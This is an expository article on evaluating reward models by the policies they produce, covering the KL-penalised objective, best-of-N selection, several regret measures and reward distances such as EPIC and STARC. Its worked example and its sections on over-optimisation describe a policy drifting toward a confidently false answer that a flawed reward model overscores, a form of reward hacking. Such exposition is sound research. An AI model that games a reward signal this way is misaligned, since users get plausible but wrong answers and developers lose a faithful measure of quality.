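# Judging reward models by the policies trained on them

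## How a reward model turns into a policy

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that estimates how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The reward model scores the responses instead of people at this last stage because a training run generates far more responses than anyone could read.

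Benchmarks usually test a reward model on a fixed set of response pairs, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. This test is easy to run and repeat. Developers, however, want a reward model that helps produce a good language model at the end of tuning, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not yield stronger language models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge a reward model by the language model it helps to produce.

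The literature takes its terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the reference policy is the model before tuning. The true reward is the quality that the reward model should predict. Nobody can observe it directly, so experimenters often use a stronger "gold" reward model instead.

### From comparisons to scores

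Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a perfect one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record used to fit a reward model consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

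Real comparison datasets are large and noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors and a comparison dataset with some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned in this way. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

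Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 99.3% for a difference of 5. The formula assumes that a single reward explains all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when preferences are circular or annotators want different things.

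Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises the average over the data. If the winner's score is ahead by 2, the pair costs 0.13. If it is behind by 2, the pair costs 2.13, and equal scores cost 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Developers usually build r from a language model by swapping its final layer for one that outputs a single number.

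The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the data do not determine the level of the scores. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences. A score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another is therefore no evidence that the second response is better. The InstructGPT team set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Comparisons do carry some information about how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, because doubling the gap between their scores changes the predicted probability. This requires choices noisy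 enough to keep those probabilities away from 0 and 1.

### Accuracy and pairwise error

Accuracy, the usual benchmark measure, is the share of response pairs that the reward model orders the same way as the true reward (in practice, the same way as the human labels). Razin and colleagues define it over an explicit distribution of pairs, which matters because the same reward model can have very different accuracies on different collections of pairs.

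Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define pairwise error by comparing how two rewards rank two responses drawn independently from the reference policy. Opposite rankings count as 1, a tie under only one of the rewards counts as one half, and agreement counts as 0. The pairwise error is the average of these counts. If no pair is tied under only one reward, it equals one minus the accuracy on the same pairs. Stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves both measures unchanged.

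Consider a single prompt to which the reference policy gives only four responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | −3 | 5 |

The learned reward matches the true reward on A, B and C. It is wrong only on D, which turns up once in a hundred draws. D is the worst of the four responses but gets the highest score. It could be, for example, a confident, well-formatted answer that is false.

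The two rewards disagree on a pair of draws from the reference policy only when exactly one draw is D. The probability of this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so the pairwise error is just under 2% and the accuracy just over 98%. (If both draws give the same response, both rewards show a tie, which counts as agreement.) Weighting the six possible pairs of different responses equally lowers the accuracy to 50%, because all three pairs that include D are in the wrong order.

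Preference data gathered from the reference policy would have the same imbalance as the first calculation. About one comparison in fifty would involve D, so an error in D's score would have little effect on the fitting loss.

### The penalised objective and the tilted policy

The tuning stage looks for a policy π with a high average score. Without any restraint, the search would end at the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, whatever that response was. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

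(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β, the temperature, controls how strongly π is penalized for diverging from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

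In the four-response example with β = 1, leaving the reference policy alone earns an average learned reward of 0.73 and costs nothing. Always answering with D earns 5 but pays a penalty of log 100, or 4.61, which leaves 0.39. The best policy lies between these extremes and reaches 1.44. It has an exact formula:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products, so that the probabilities add up to one.

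Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that nothing does better. Solve the formula for r(x, y), substitute the result into the objective, and for any policy π the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_β coincide, so π_β is the unique maximizer. The argument needs Z(x) to be finite, which holds whenever the rewards have an upper limit. Dymetman finds the same formula in much older work in statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization solves the formula for the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

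With the learned rewards of the example and β = 1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(learned reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.19 | 7.39 | 1.404 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.01 | 148.41 | 1.484 | 0.35 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 4.20, gives the last column. D has gone from 1% of responses to 35%. If the developer had tilted by the true reward instead, D would have shrunk to about 0.02%. The reward model agrees with the true ranking on 98% of ordinary pairs, but the resulting policy's most common response is the one the reward model misjudges.

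Exponential weighting causes this. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the tilted policy, since exponential weighting can amplify mild errors where rewards are large. The error on D was large, but the reference policy gave it a weight of only one in a hundred.

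The amount of amplification depends on β. At β = 2 the tilted policy gives D a probability of 7%, and at β = 0.5 it gives D 94%. A very high β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a β close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring response. Only the ratio of score to temperature appears in the formula, so doubling every learned reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, even though it leaves accuracy and pairwise error unchanged. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists values from 0.03 to 0.10 among those tried in standard training runs on a summarisation task, and such values could change the policy slightly with one reward model and drastically with another. Comparisons cannot identify a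 constant added to every score for a prompt, but this kind of tuning does not need it, because the constant cancels against Z(x) and leaves the tilted policy unchanged.

### Training and selection in practice

For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so developers use policy-gradient training to approach the tilted policy. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes responses that scored higher than expected more likely and the rest less likely.

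The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it, and clips each update to discourage large steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also clips updates but has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO puts it in the objective as a separate term.

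Neither algorithm is certain to reach the tilted policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual GRPO treatment of the KL term produces biased gradients, so training does not optimise the intended objective exactly. Some developers leave the penalty out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained using GRPO without a KL term or reference model, because the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of the developers' two GPUs. Without a penalty, the formula for π_β no longer describes the goal of training, and the final policy depends on other choices, such as when the developers stop training.

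Best-of-N selection avoids training altogether. One draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The procedure still defines a policy, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities. If no two responses have the same score, the chance of ending up with response y is

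F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Only the order of the scores matters. In the example, D wins whenever it appears among the draws, so its probability is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4 and 63% for N = 100. Those figures would be the same if D's learned reward were 2.1 instead of 5. The tilted policy at β = 1 would then give D only 3%.

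A larger N moves the selected responses further from the reference policy, much as a lower β does, and researchers compare the two methods by their KL divergence. Many papers have given the divergence of best-of-N as

log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence and generally not equal to it. For the four responses above, it gives 0.64 at N = 4 and 3.62 at N = 100, while the exact values are 0.56 and 2.87. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The expression is close to the exact value when every response is so rare that N draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. Long free-form answers meet this condition far more easily than yes-or-no answers.

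## Regret and gain over the reference policy

The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average true reward of its responses. In the four-response example, the reference policy has a value of 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.65. To judge a reward model by the policy it leads to, researchers compare the tuned policy's value with that of another policy. They disagree about which policy to compare it with, and a reward model can do well in one comparison and badly in another.

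### Gain over the reference

The simplest comparison is with the policy before tuning:

gain = J(π) − J(π_ref)

A positive gain means that tuning improved the responses. If a developer tilts the example's reference policy by the learned reward at β = 2, the resulting policy has a value of 0.71, a gain of 0.06. At β = 1 the value is −0.20 and the gain is −0.85, so it would have been better not to tune. The developer couldn't detect this loss from the learned reward, whose average rises from 0.73 under the reference policy to 1.31 at β = 2 and 2.63 at β = 1. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

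Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted this pattern for language models. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and their curves therefore show the gain directly. They also rescaled the true reward to have a variance of one, because a gain in raw reward points is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores spread.

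A gain of 0.06 over the reference policy could be nearly all the improvement possible or a small part of it. Finding out requires comparing the trained policy with a better one, called the comparator policy. The regret is the comparator policy's value minus the trained policy's value.

### Regret against a policy trained on the true reward

An obvious comparator is the policy that the same tuning would have produced with a perfect reward model. Call it π*. It has the same starting point, optimiser and settings as π, but the true reward replaces the learned one:

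regret = J(π*) − J(π)

Tilting by the true reward at β = 2 gives a policy worth 1.00, so the learned reward's regret is 0.29. At β = 1 the true-reward policy is worth 1.33 and the regret is 1.53.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, turn the comparison into a ratio, the normalised drop ratio:

(J(π) − J(π_ref)) / (J(π*) − J(π_ref))

The numerator is the gain with the learned reward and the denominator is the gain with the true reward. Despite the word "drop", higher is better. A ratio of 1 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, 0 means tuning produced no gain, and a negative ratio means tuning made the policy worse. The table below gives all these quantities for the example, from weak optimisation to strong.

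| β | Value, learned reward | Gain over the reference | Value, true reward | Regret | Normalised drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.85 | 1.33 | 1.53 | −1.24 |
| 0.5 | −2.73 | −3.38 | 1.75 | 4.49 | −3.06 |

Every row uses the same reward model, which is 98% accurate on pairs from the reference policy. Its regret depends on β and the comparator, so it has no single regret score until both are fixed.

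If the starting policy, optimiser and settings are fixed, and tuning on the true reward improves the policy, then the gain, the regret and the normalised drop ratio all rank competing reward models in the same order, because J(π_ref) and J(π*) are the same for every candidate. A team that only wants to choose between two reward models for one planned training run can therefore use the gain and avoid having to find π*. The ratio becomes useful when the true reward changes between comparisons. Wen and colleagues needed it because they used each of ten reward models in turn as the true reward, and the ten had different scales. The ratio is unreliable when tuning on the true reward barely improves the policy, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in measuring it change the ratio greatly.

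This kind of regret can also be negative. Suppose a reward model gives every response exactly twice its true reward. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so at β = 2 the policy is worth 1.33, while the comparator is worth 1.00. The regret is −0.33 and the normalised drop ratio is 1.92. The reward model appears better than the true reward only because doubling the scores weakens the relative penalty for leaving the reference policy. Under best-of-N selection, the expected regret can't be negative, because selection ignores the scale of the scores and no rule for picking one of N draws can do better on average than picking the draw with the highest true reward.

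### Regret within the same KL budget

Two policies trained with the same β can move different distances from the reference policy. At β = 1 in the example, the KL divergence from the reference is 1.19 for the policy tilted by the learned reward and 0.33 for the policy tilted by the true reward. One could object that the learned-reward policy had much more freedom to change and should be compared with a policy that had the same freedom.

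Wen and colleagues' formal definition of regret meets this objection. Let λ be the tuned policy's KL divergence from the reference, and consider all policies π′ whose divergence is within λ. The regret is

(max J(π′) − J(π)) / (max J(π′) − min J(π′))

where the maximum and the minimum run over those policies. The score is 0 for the best policy within the budget and 1 for the worst. A developer can read it as the share of the achievable range that the reward model threw away.

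At β = 1, the best policy within a budget of 1.19 is worth 1.87 and the worst is worth −0.97. The learned reward's policy is worth −0.20, which gives it a score of 0.73, where lower is better. At β = 2, the budget is 0.16, the range is 0.14 to 1.13, and the policy scores 0.42. The untuned reference policy's score also changes with the range, from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.48 at β = 2. Tuning therefore did much worse than the reference at β = 1 and slightly better at β = 2, which agrees with the gains.

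For a real language model, nobody knows the best policy within a KL budget, and it is hard to stop a training run at an exact divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced the normalised drop ratio as a computable substitute. A KL budget is also an inconsistent measure across optimisers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they point out that some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting any reward. Such changes give the policy a larger budget, so it is compared with a better policy.

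### Regret against a comparator that the analyst names

Theoretical work often leaves the comparator open. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define regret one prompt at a time as

J(π*; x) − J(π; x)

where π* is now any policy with a high reward that the analyst cares to name. In the example, one could name the policy that always answers with C, the best response. It is worth 2, and the learned reward's policy at β = 1 has a regret of 2.20 against it.

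The choice of comparator affects how strong a guarantee is possible. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference policy covers a comparator by averaging π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the comparator's own responses. This average is 1 if the two policies are identical and grows as the comparator gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for the policy that always answers with C, and about 1.8 for the policy tilted by the true reward at β = 1. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker for comparators with a higher average, so a small regret bound means little unless the reader knows which comparator it uses.

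Higuchi and colleagues use a tilted policy at a finite temperature, β*, as the target instead of the single best response because, they argue, people rarely want the same top answer every time in open-ended writing. If the developer deploys the learned reward at a different temperature, both the temperature difference and the errors in the learned reward contribute to the regret. Suppose the target in the example is the true-reward policy at β* = 1, worth 1.33, and the developer deploys the learned reward at β = 2. The regret is 0.62, of which 0.33 comes from the higher temperature and would remain with a perfect reward model, and 0.29 comes from the errors in the learned reward.

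Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, separates two criteria that papers on preference learning can easily confuse. Temperature-zero regret looks only at the response that each reward ranks first:

r*(x, top response under r*) − r*(x, top response under the learned reward)

averaged over prompts, where r* is the true reward. In the example it is 2 − (−3) = 5, whatever β is. KL-regularised regret looks at the whole policy and includes the penalty in the value. It is the penalised objective of the best tilted policy minus the penalised objective of the learned one, both under the true reward, and it simplifies to

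β · KL(π ‖ π*)

with π* the true-reward policy at the same β. In the example it is 0.44 at β = 2 and 2.39 at β = 1. This quantity cannot be negative, so it catches the reward model that doubles every true score. That reward model has a temperature-zero regret of 0, because its ranking is perfect, but at β = 2 its KL-regularised regret is 0.16, because it pushes the policy further than the developer asked for.

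Temperature-zero regret suits a developer who will use the reward model to find the best answer, and KL-regularised regret suits one who will sample from the tuned policy. The choice affects how much data a reward model seems to need. Kang proves that with n comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected temperature-zero regret shrinks exponentially in n, while the earlier bound on KL-regularised regret shrinks only like 1/n. A reward model can therefore identify the best answers with far less data than it takes to get the policy's other probabilities right. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions the learner can fit, and that every prompt has a single best response that is better than all others by some minimum margin. Kang defends the margin as a difference large enough for users to notice. This assumption is demanding for many chatbot requests, since dozens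 of differently worded answers may be about equally good.

### Worst-case regret over plausible rewards

All the criteria so far need the true reward, at least in principle. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask instead how large the regret could be if the true reward were any function reasonably close to the learned one. They pick the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible:

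minimise over π: max over plausible r of [max over π′ of J_r(π′) − J_r(π)]

J_r is the value of a policy when r is the true reward, and the comparator π′ is the best policy for the same r, chosen with hindsight. The plausible rewards are those within a distance δ of the learned reward. In the full theory, each plausible reward is a probability distribution over reward functions, to allow for users who want different things, and the distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance. Wang and colleagues prove that only the average reward under each distribution matters. In the version they turn into an algorithm, the problem reduces to single reward functions whose scores for a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total.

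An older approach, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the policy's worst-case value and has no comparator. Wang and colleagues argue that it is too cautious. Given the same set of plausible rewards, the older approach subtracts a penalty that depends only on the policy's largest probability, not on which response has it. The regret version also hedges, but it starts from the top of the learned ranking and adds lower-ranked responses only as δ grows. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks every response correctly and errs only in the size of the gaps between them, the regret version never yields a lower true value than the older approach.

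The four-response example breaks that condition. The learned scores are off by 8, all on D, so let δ = 8. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives B a probability of 12.5%, C 25% and D 62.5%. Its worst-case regret is 4.25, which would occur if D were really worth 13. Under the actual rewards, the policy is worth −1.25. Maximising the worst-case value instead allows an even spread over the four responses, which is worth 0. The guarantee about worst-case regret holds here, since the policy's actual regret against always answering with C is 3.25. But the policy is much worse than the reference, because the method relies on the learned ranking, which wrongly puts D first.

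Real reward models fall between a perfect ranking and this one. Wang and colleagues tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a reward model that agreed with a stronger one on 85.7% of pairs. At its best point in training, their method gained 1.43 over the initial policy, as scored by the stronger model, against 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method, averaged over five runs. The ordering supports their case against worst-case value. The margin over GRPO deserves more caution, since they used the stronger model to set the initial size of δ and to choose other settings. A developer without anything close to the true reward could not tune the method as well.

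(The word "regret" has a separate meaning in models of how annotators judge, where, as Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, explains, it measures how far a stretch of behaviour deviates from optimal behaviour.)

### What stands in for the true reward

Experimenters can choose among several substitutes for the true reward, and the choice limits which of the criteria they can compute.

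Human votes on the finished policies come closest to measuring what developers care about. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to tune one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-ranked response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained a new policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization. The nine policies differed only in the reward model used to train them. The researchers put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days, including votes on the untuned model and two other baselines.

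Because the untuned model took part, the results show how much each reward model's policy gained over it. The untuned model scored 1178 on the site's rating scale. Five of the tuned policies scored higher, the best at 1216, and four scored slightly lower, between 1172 and 1176. On the usual Elo-type scale, the best policy's 38-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons with the untuned model. The 95% intervals extend about ten points either way, so the four low scores are consistent with no change, but a full round of tuning on those four widely used reward models still produced no visible benefit.

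Votes of this kind cannot measure the regret against a policy trained on the true reward, because people cannot judge every response that such training generates. A gold reward model removes this obstacle because it can score any response with very little compute, so an experimenter can follow the true reward throughout training or train a comparator policy on it directly. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is made much larger than the others because human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture, and the difference in size imitates that gap.

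A gold model may share blind spots with the reward models under test, especially when they come from the same family. A policy that exploits a shared weakness would then appear to improve. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used the base version of DeBERTa-v3 as the training model and the large version as the evaluation model. Wen and colleagues trained all ten of their reward models from the same Llama model and varied only how many training labels they flipped, so the models' errors may look more like random noise than the errors of reward models in practice do.

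For mathematics, programming and similar tasks, a program can check the answer, so the true reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Huang and colleagues use accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the true reward, and their theory also allows for proof checkers and unit tests. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from several benchmarks with checkable answers. They plotted how often the response a reward model scored highest among K was correct, as K rose from 1 to 32, alongside the curve for a perfect selector. The distance between the two curves is the regret against best-of-K selection by the true reward, and measuring it requires no training. Correctness is a narrower target than preference, and Frick and colleagues found that reward models' results on checkable answers predicted the later human votes less well than their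 accuracy on human preferences did.

Researchers can also average the finished policy's scores on several task benchmarks. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, using PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and the best tuned policy scored above 60.3, the average for an existing version tuned by direct preference optimization. Such an average is easy to reproduce and covers several skills, but it may not measure what the reward model learned to predict. For example, training with a reward model might make answers clearer and more polite without changing the policy's mathematics score.

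### Cost and confounding

Training a policy for every reward model is prohibitively expensive according to Frick and colleagues, who say the cost limited them to nine reward models. It also slows down work on reward models, since a team that changes its data or its loss must wait for a complete tuning run and an evaluation to learn whether the change helped. As the example shows, a single run covers only one setting of the optimiser. Measuring regret against a policy trained on the true reward requires a further run for π*, although that run can be reused for every reward model under the same conditions.

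The other main objection is that a poor policy does not show what went wrong, because a good reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) raised this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* for reinforcement learning in general, where researchers had usually judged a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching the agent. Wen and colleagues make the same point about language models, where the tuned policy's performance cannot show whether undesirable behaviour comes from the reward model or from the optimisation.

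Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a different base than the policy, such as a Llama Instruct model paired with a Tulu policy, often failed to improve the policy even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. The gap remained at a second penalty strength. A developer who saw only the disappointing policy might discard a reward model that would have worked well with another starting point. Frick and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the base model and tuning algorithm they used.

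Training a comparator, π*, on the true reward helps to separate the possible causes of a small gain. If π* also barely improves on the reference policy, the optimiser or its settings are a likely cause. If π* improves a great deal and π does not, the reward model is the more likely cause. The separation is incomplete, because an optimiser may work well with one reward and badly with another of equal quality. Best-of-N selection avoids training failures, but a developer who plans to use PPO then has to assume that the result also holds for PPO.

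A reward model can also be wrong when the policy trained on it is good. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. The same failure has many chances to occur with language models, because a reward model that passed its test with one policy and one set of prompts may later score a stronger policy on different prompts. Any measure of gain or regret computed from a finished policy tests the reward model only on the responses that policy gives. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions with each other directly, without training a policy.

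## Distances between reward functions that bound regret

When the true reward is available, as on some benchmarks, one can compare a reward model with it directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one set of scores from the other is a poor way to compare them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward and a large positive multiple of it can have very different values but always order policies the same way. A tiny positive multiple and a tiny negative multiple have almost equal values but order policies in opposite ways. A useful distance must ignore differences that cannot affect the choice of policy.

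### EPIC: correlation after removing shaping

Gleave and colleagues built the first such distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in 2020 for agents that act over many steps. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and reaches a new state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for this transition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ < 1.

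Apart from rescaling, only one kind of change to the reward leaves the best policy the same in every environment. This change, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each transition, where Φ gives every state a number. A designer might use it to pay a robot for steps towards a door and charge it for steps away. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the robot cannot influence. EPIC's first step removes any shaping by replacing R with a canonical version:

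C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the analyst chooses. If shaping raises the reward for leaving s, it raises the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

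D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for the learned reward, instead of the best policy for the true reward, has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. The guarantee is therefore weak if the test data rarely include what the optimised policy does.

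In a simulated maze, two learned rewards with distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced policies almost as good as one trained on the true reward, while two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, produced poor ones. The distance was less reliable for Mirage, a reward Gleave and colleagues designed to match the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Mirage's distance was 0.02 on data from random actions and nearly zero on data from an expert, but the policy trained on it was as bad as the worst of the others. Mixing the two kinds of data raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixed data included more visits to the remote spot.

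EPIC's first step has another problem with learned rewards. It pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, that were not in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced DARD, a distance that draws the next states from a model of the environment. In a robot-arm task, policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 33, and policies trained on one learned from numerical labels earned 82. EPIC put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.17 against 0.18), while DARD ranked the two correctly (0.06 against 0.05). The paper does not derive a regret bound for DARD.

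### STARC: bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, generalised the recipe to a family of distances with three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Remove potential shaping, and also any shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keeps the action's average reward the same. One way is to replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′, where V(s) is the expected future reward from s under some fixed policy.
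2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size, so that rescaling a reward has no effect.
3. Measure. Take an ordinary distance between the two normalised rewards.

Suppose a developer replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ because the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for every such replacement,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

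Here J is value under the true reward, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all policies. If the measure is sound, a small distance rules out losing a large share of the achievable range. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that some replacement loses at least L · (max J − min J) · d, so a large distance means that a bad replacement exists. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

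EPIC has neither property. Its bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same value, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may be most of the difference between those policies. Two rewards can also have a positive EPIC distance even though they order all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already shown that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because if actions don't affect what happens next, all policies may do equally well whatever the rewards. STARC avoids this problem because its distances depend on the environment.

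Skalse and colleagues calculated how well 223 measures correlated with the regret between optimal policies. They used 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, squared differences (L₂ norm) | 0.856 |
| STARC, absolute differences (L₁ norm) | 0.873 |

The choice of normalising and measuring methods mattered a great deal. Combining EPIC's first step with a different pair of norms, both based on the largest single difference, reduced the correlation to 0.052.

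In a larger environment, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The order was right, but a developer could not have used these numbers in a regret bound. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that computing V can take about as much work as learning a policy, which is the work these distances were supposed to avoid.

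### One prompt, one response

The calculation is much simpler for a language model that answers a single prompt. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends there. Canonicalising means subtracting the average score for each prompt, which sampling can estimate with little compute. One then divides each reward function's scores by a single number, so that their spread is 1, and compares the two functions. With squared differences and the same weights throughout, EPIC and STARC are the same calculation, up to a factor of two.

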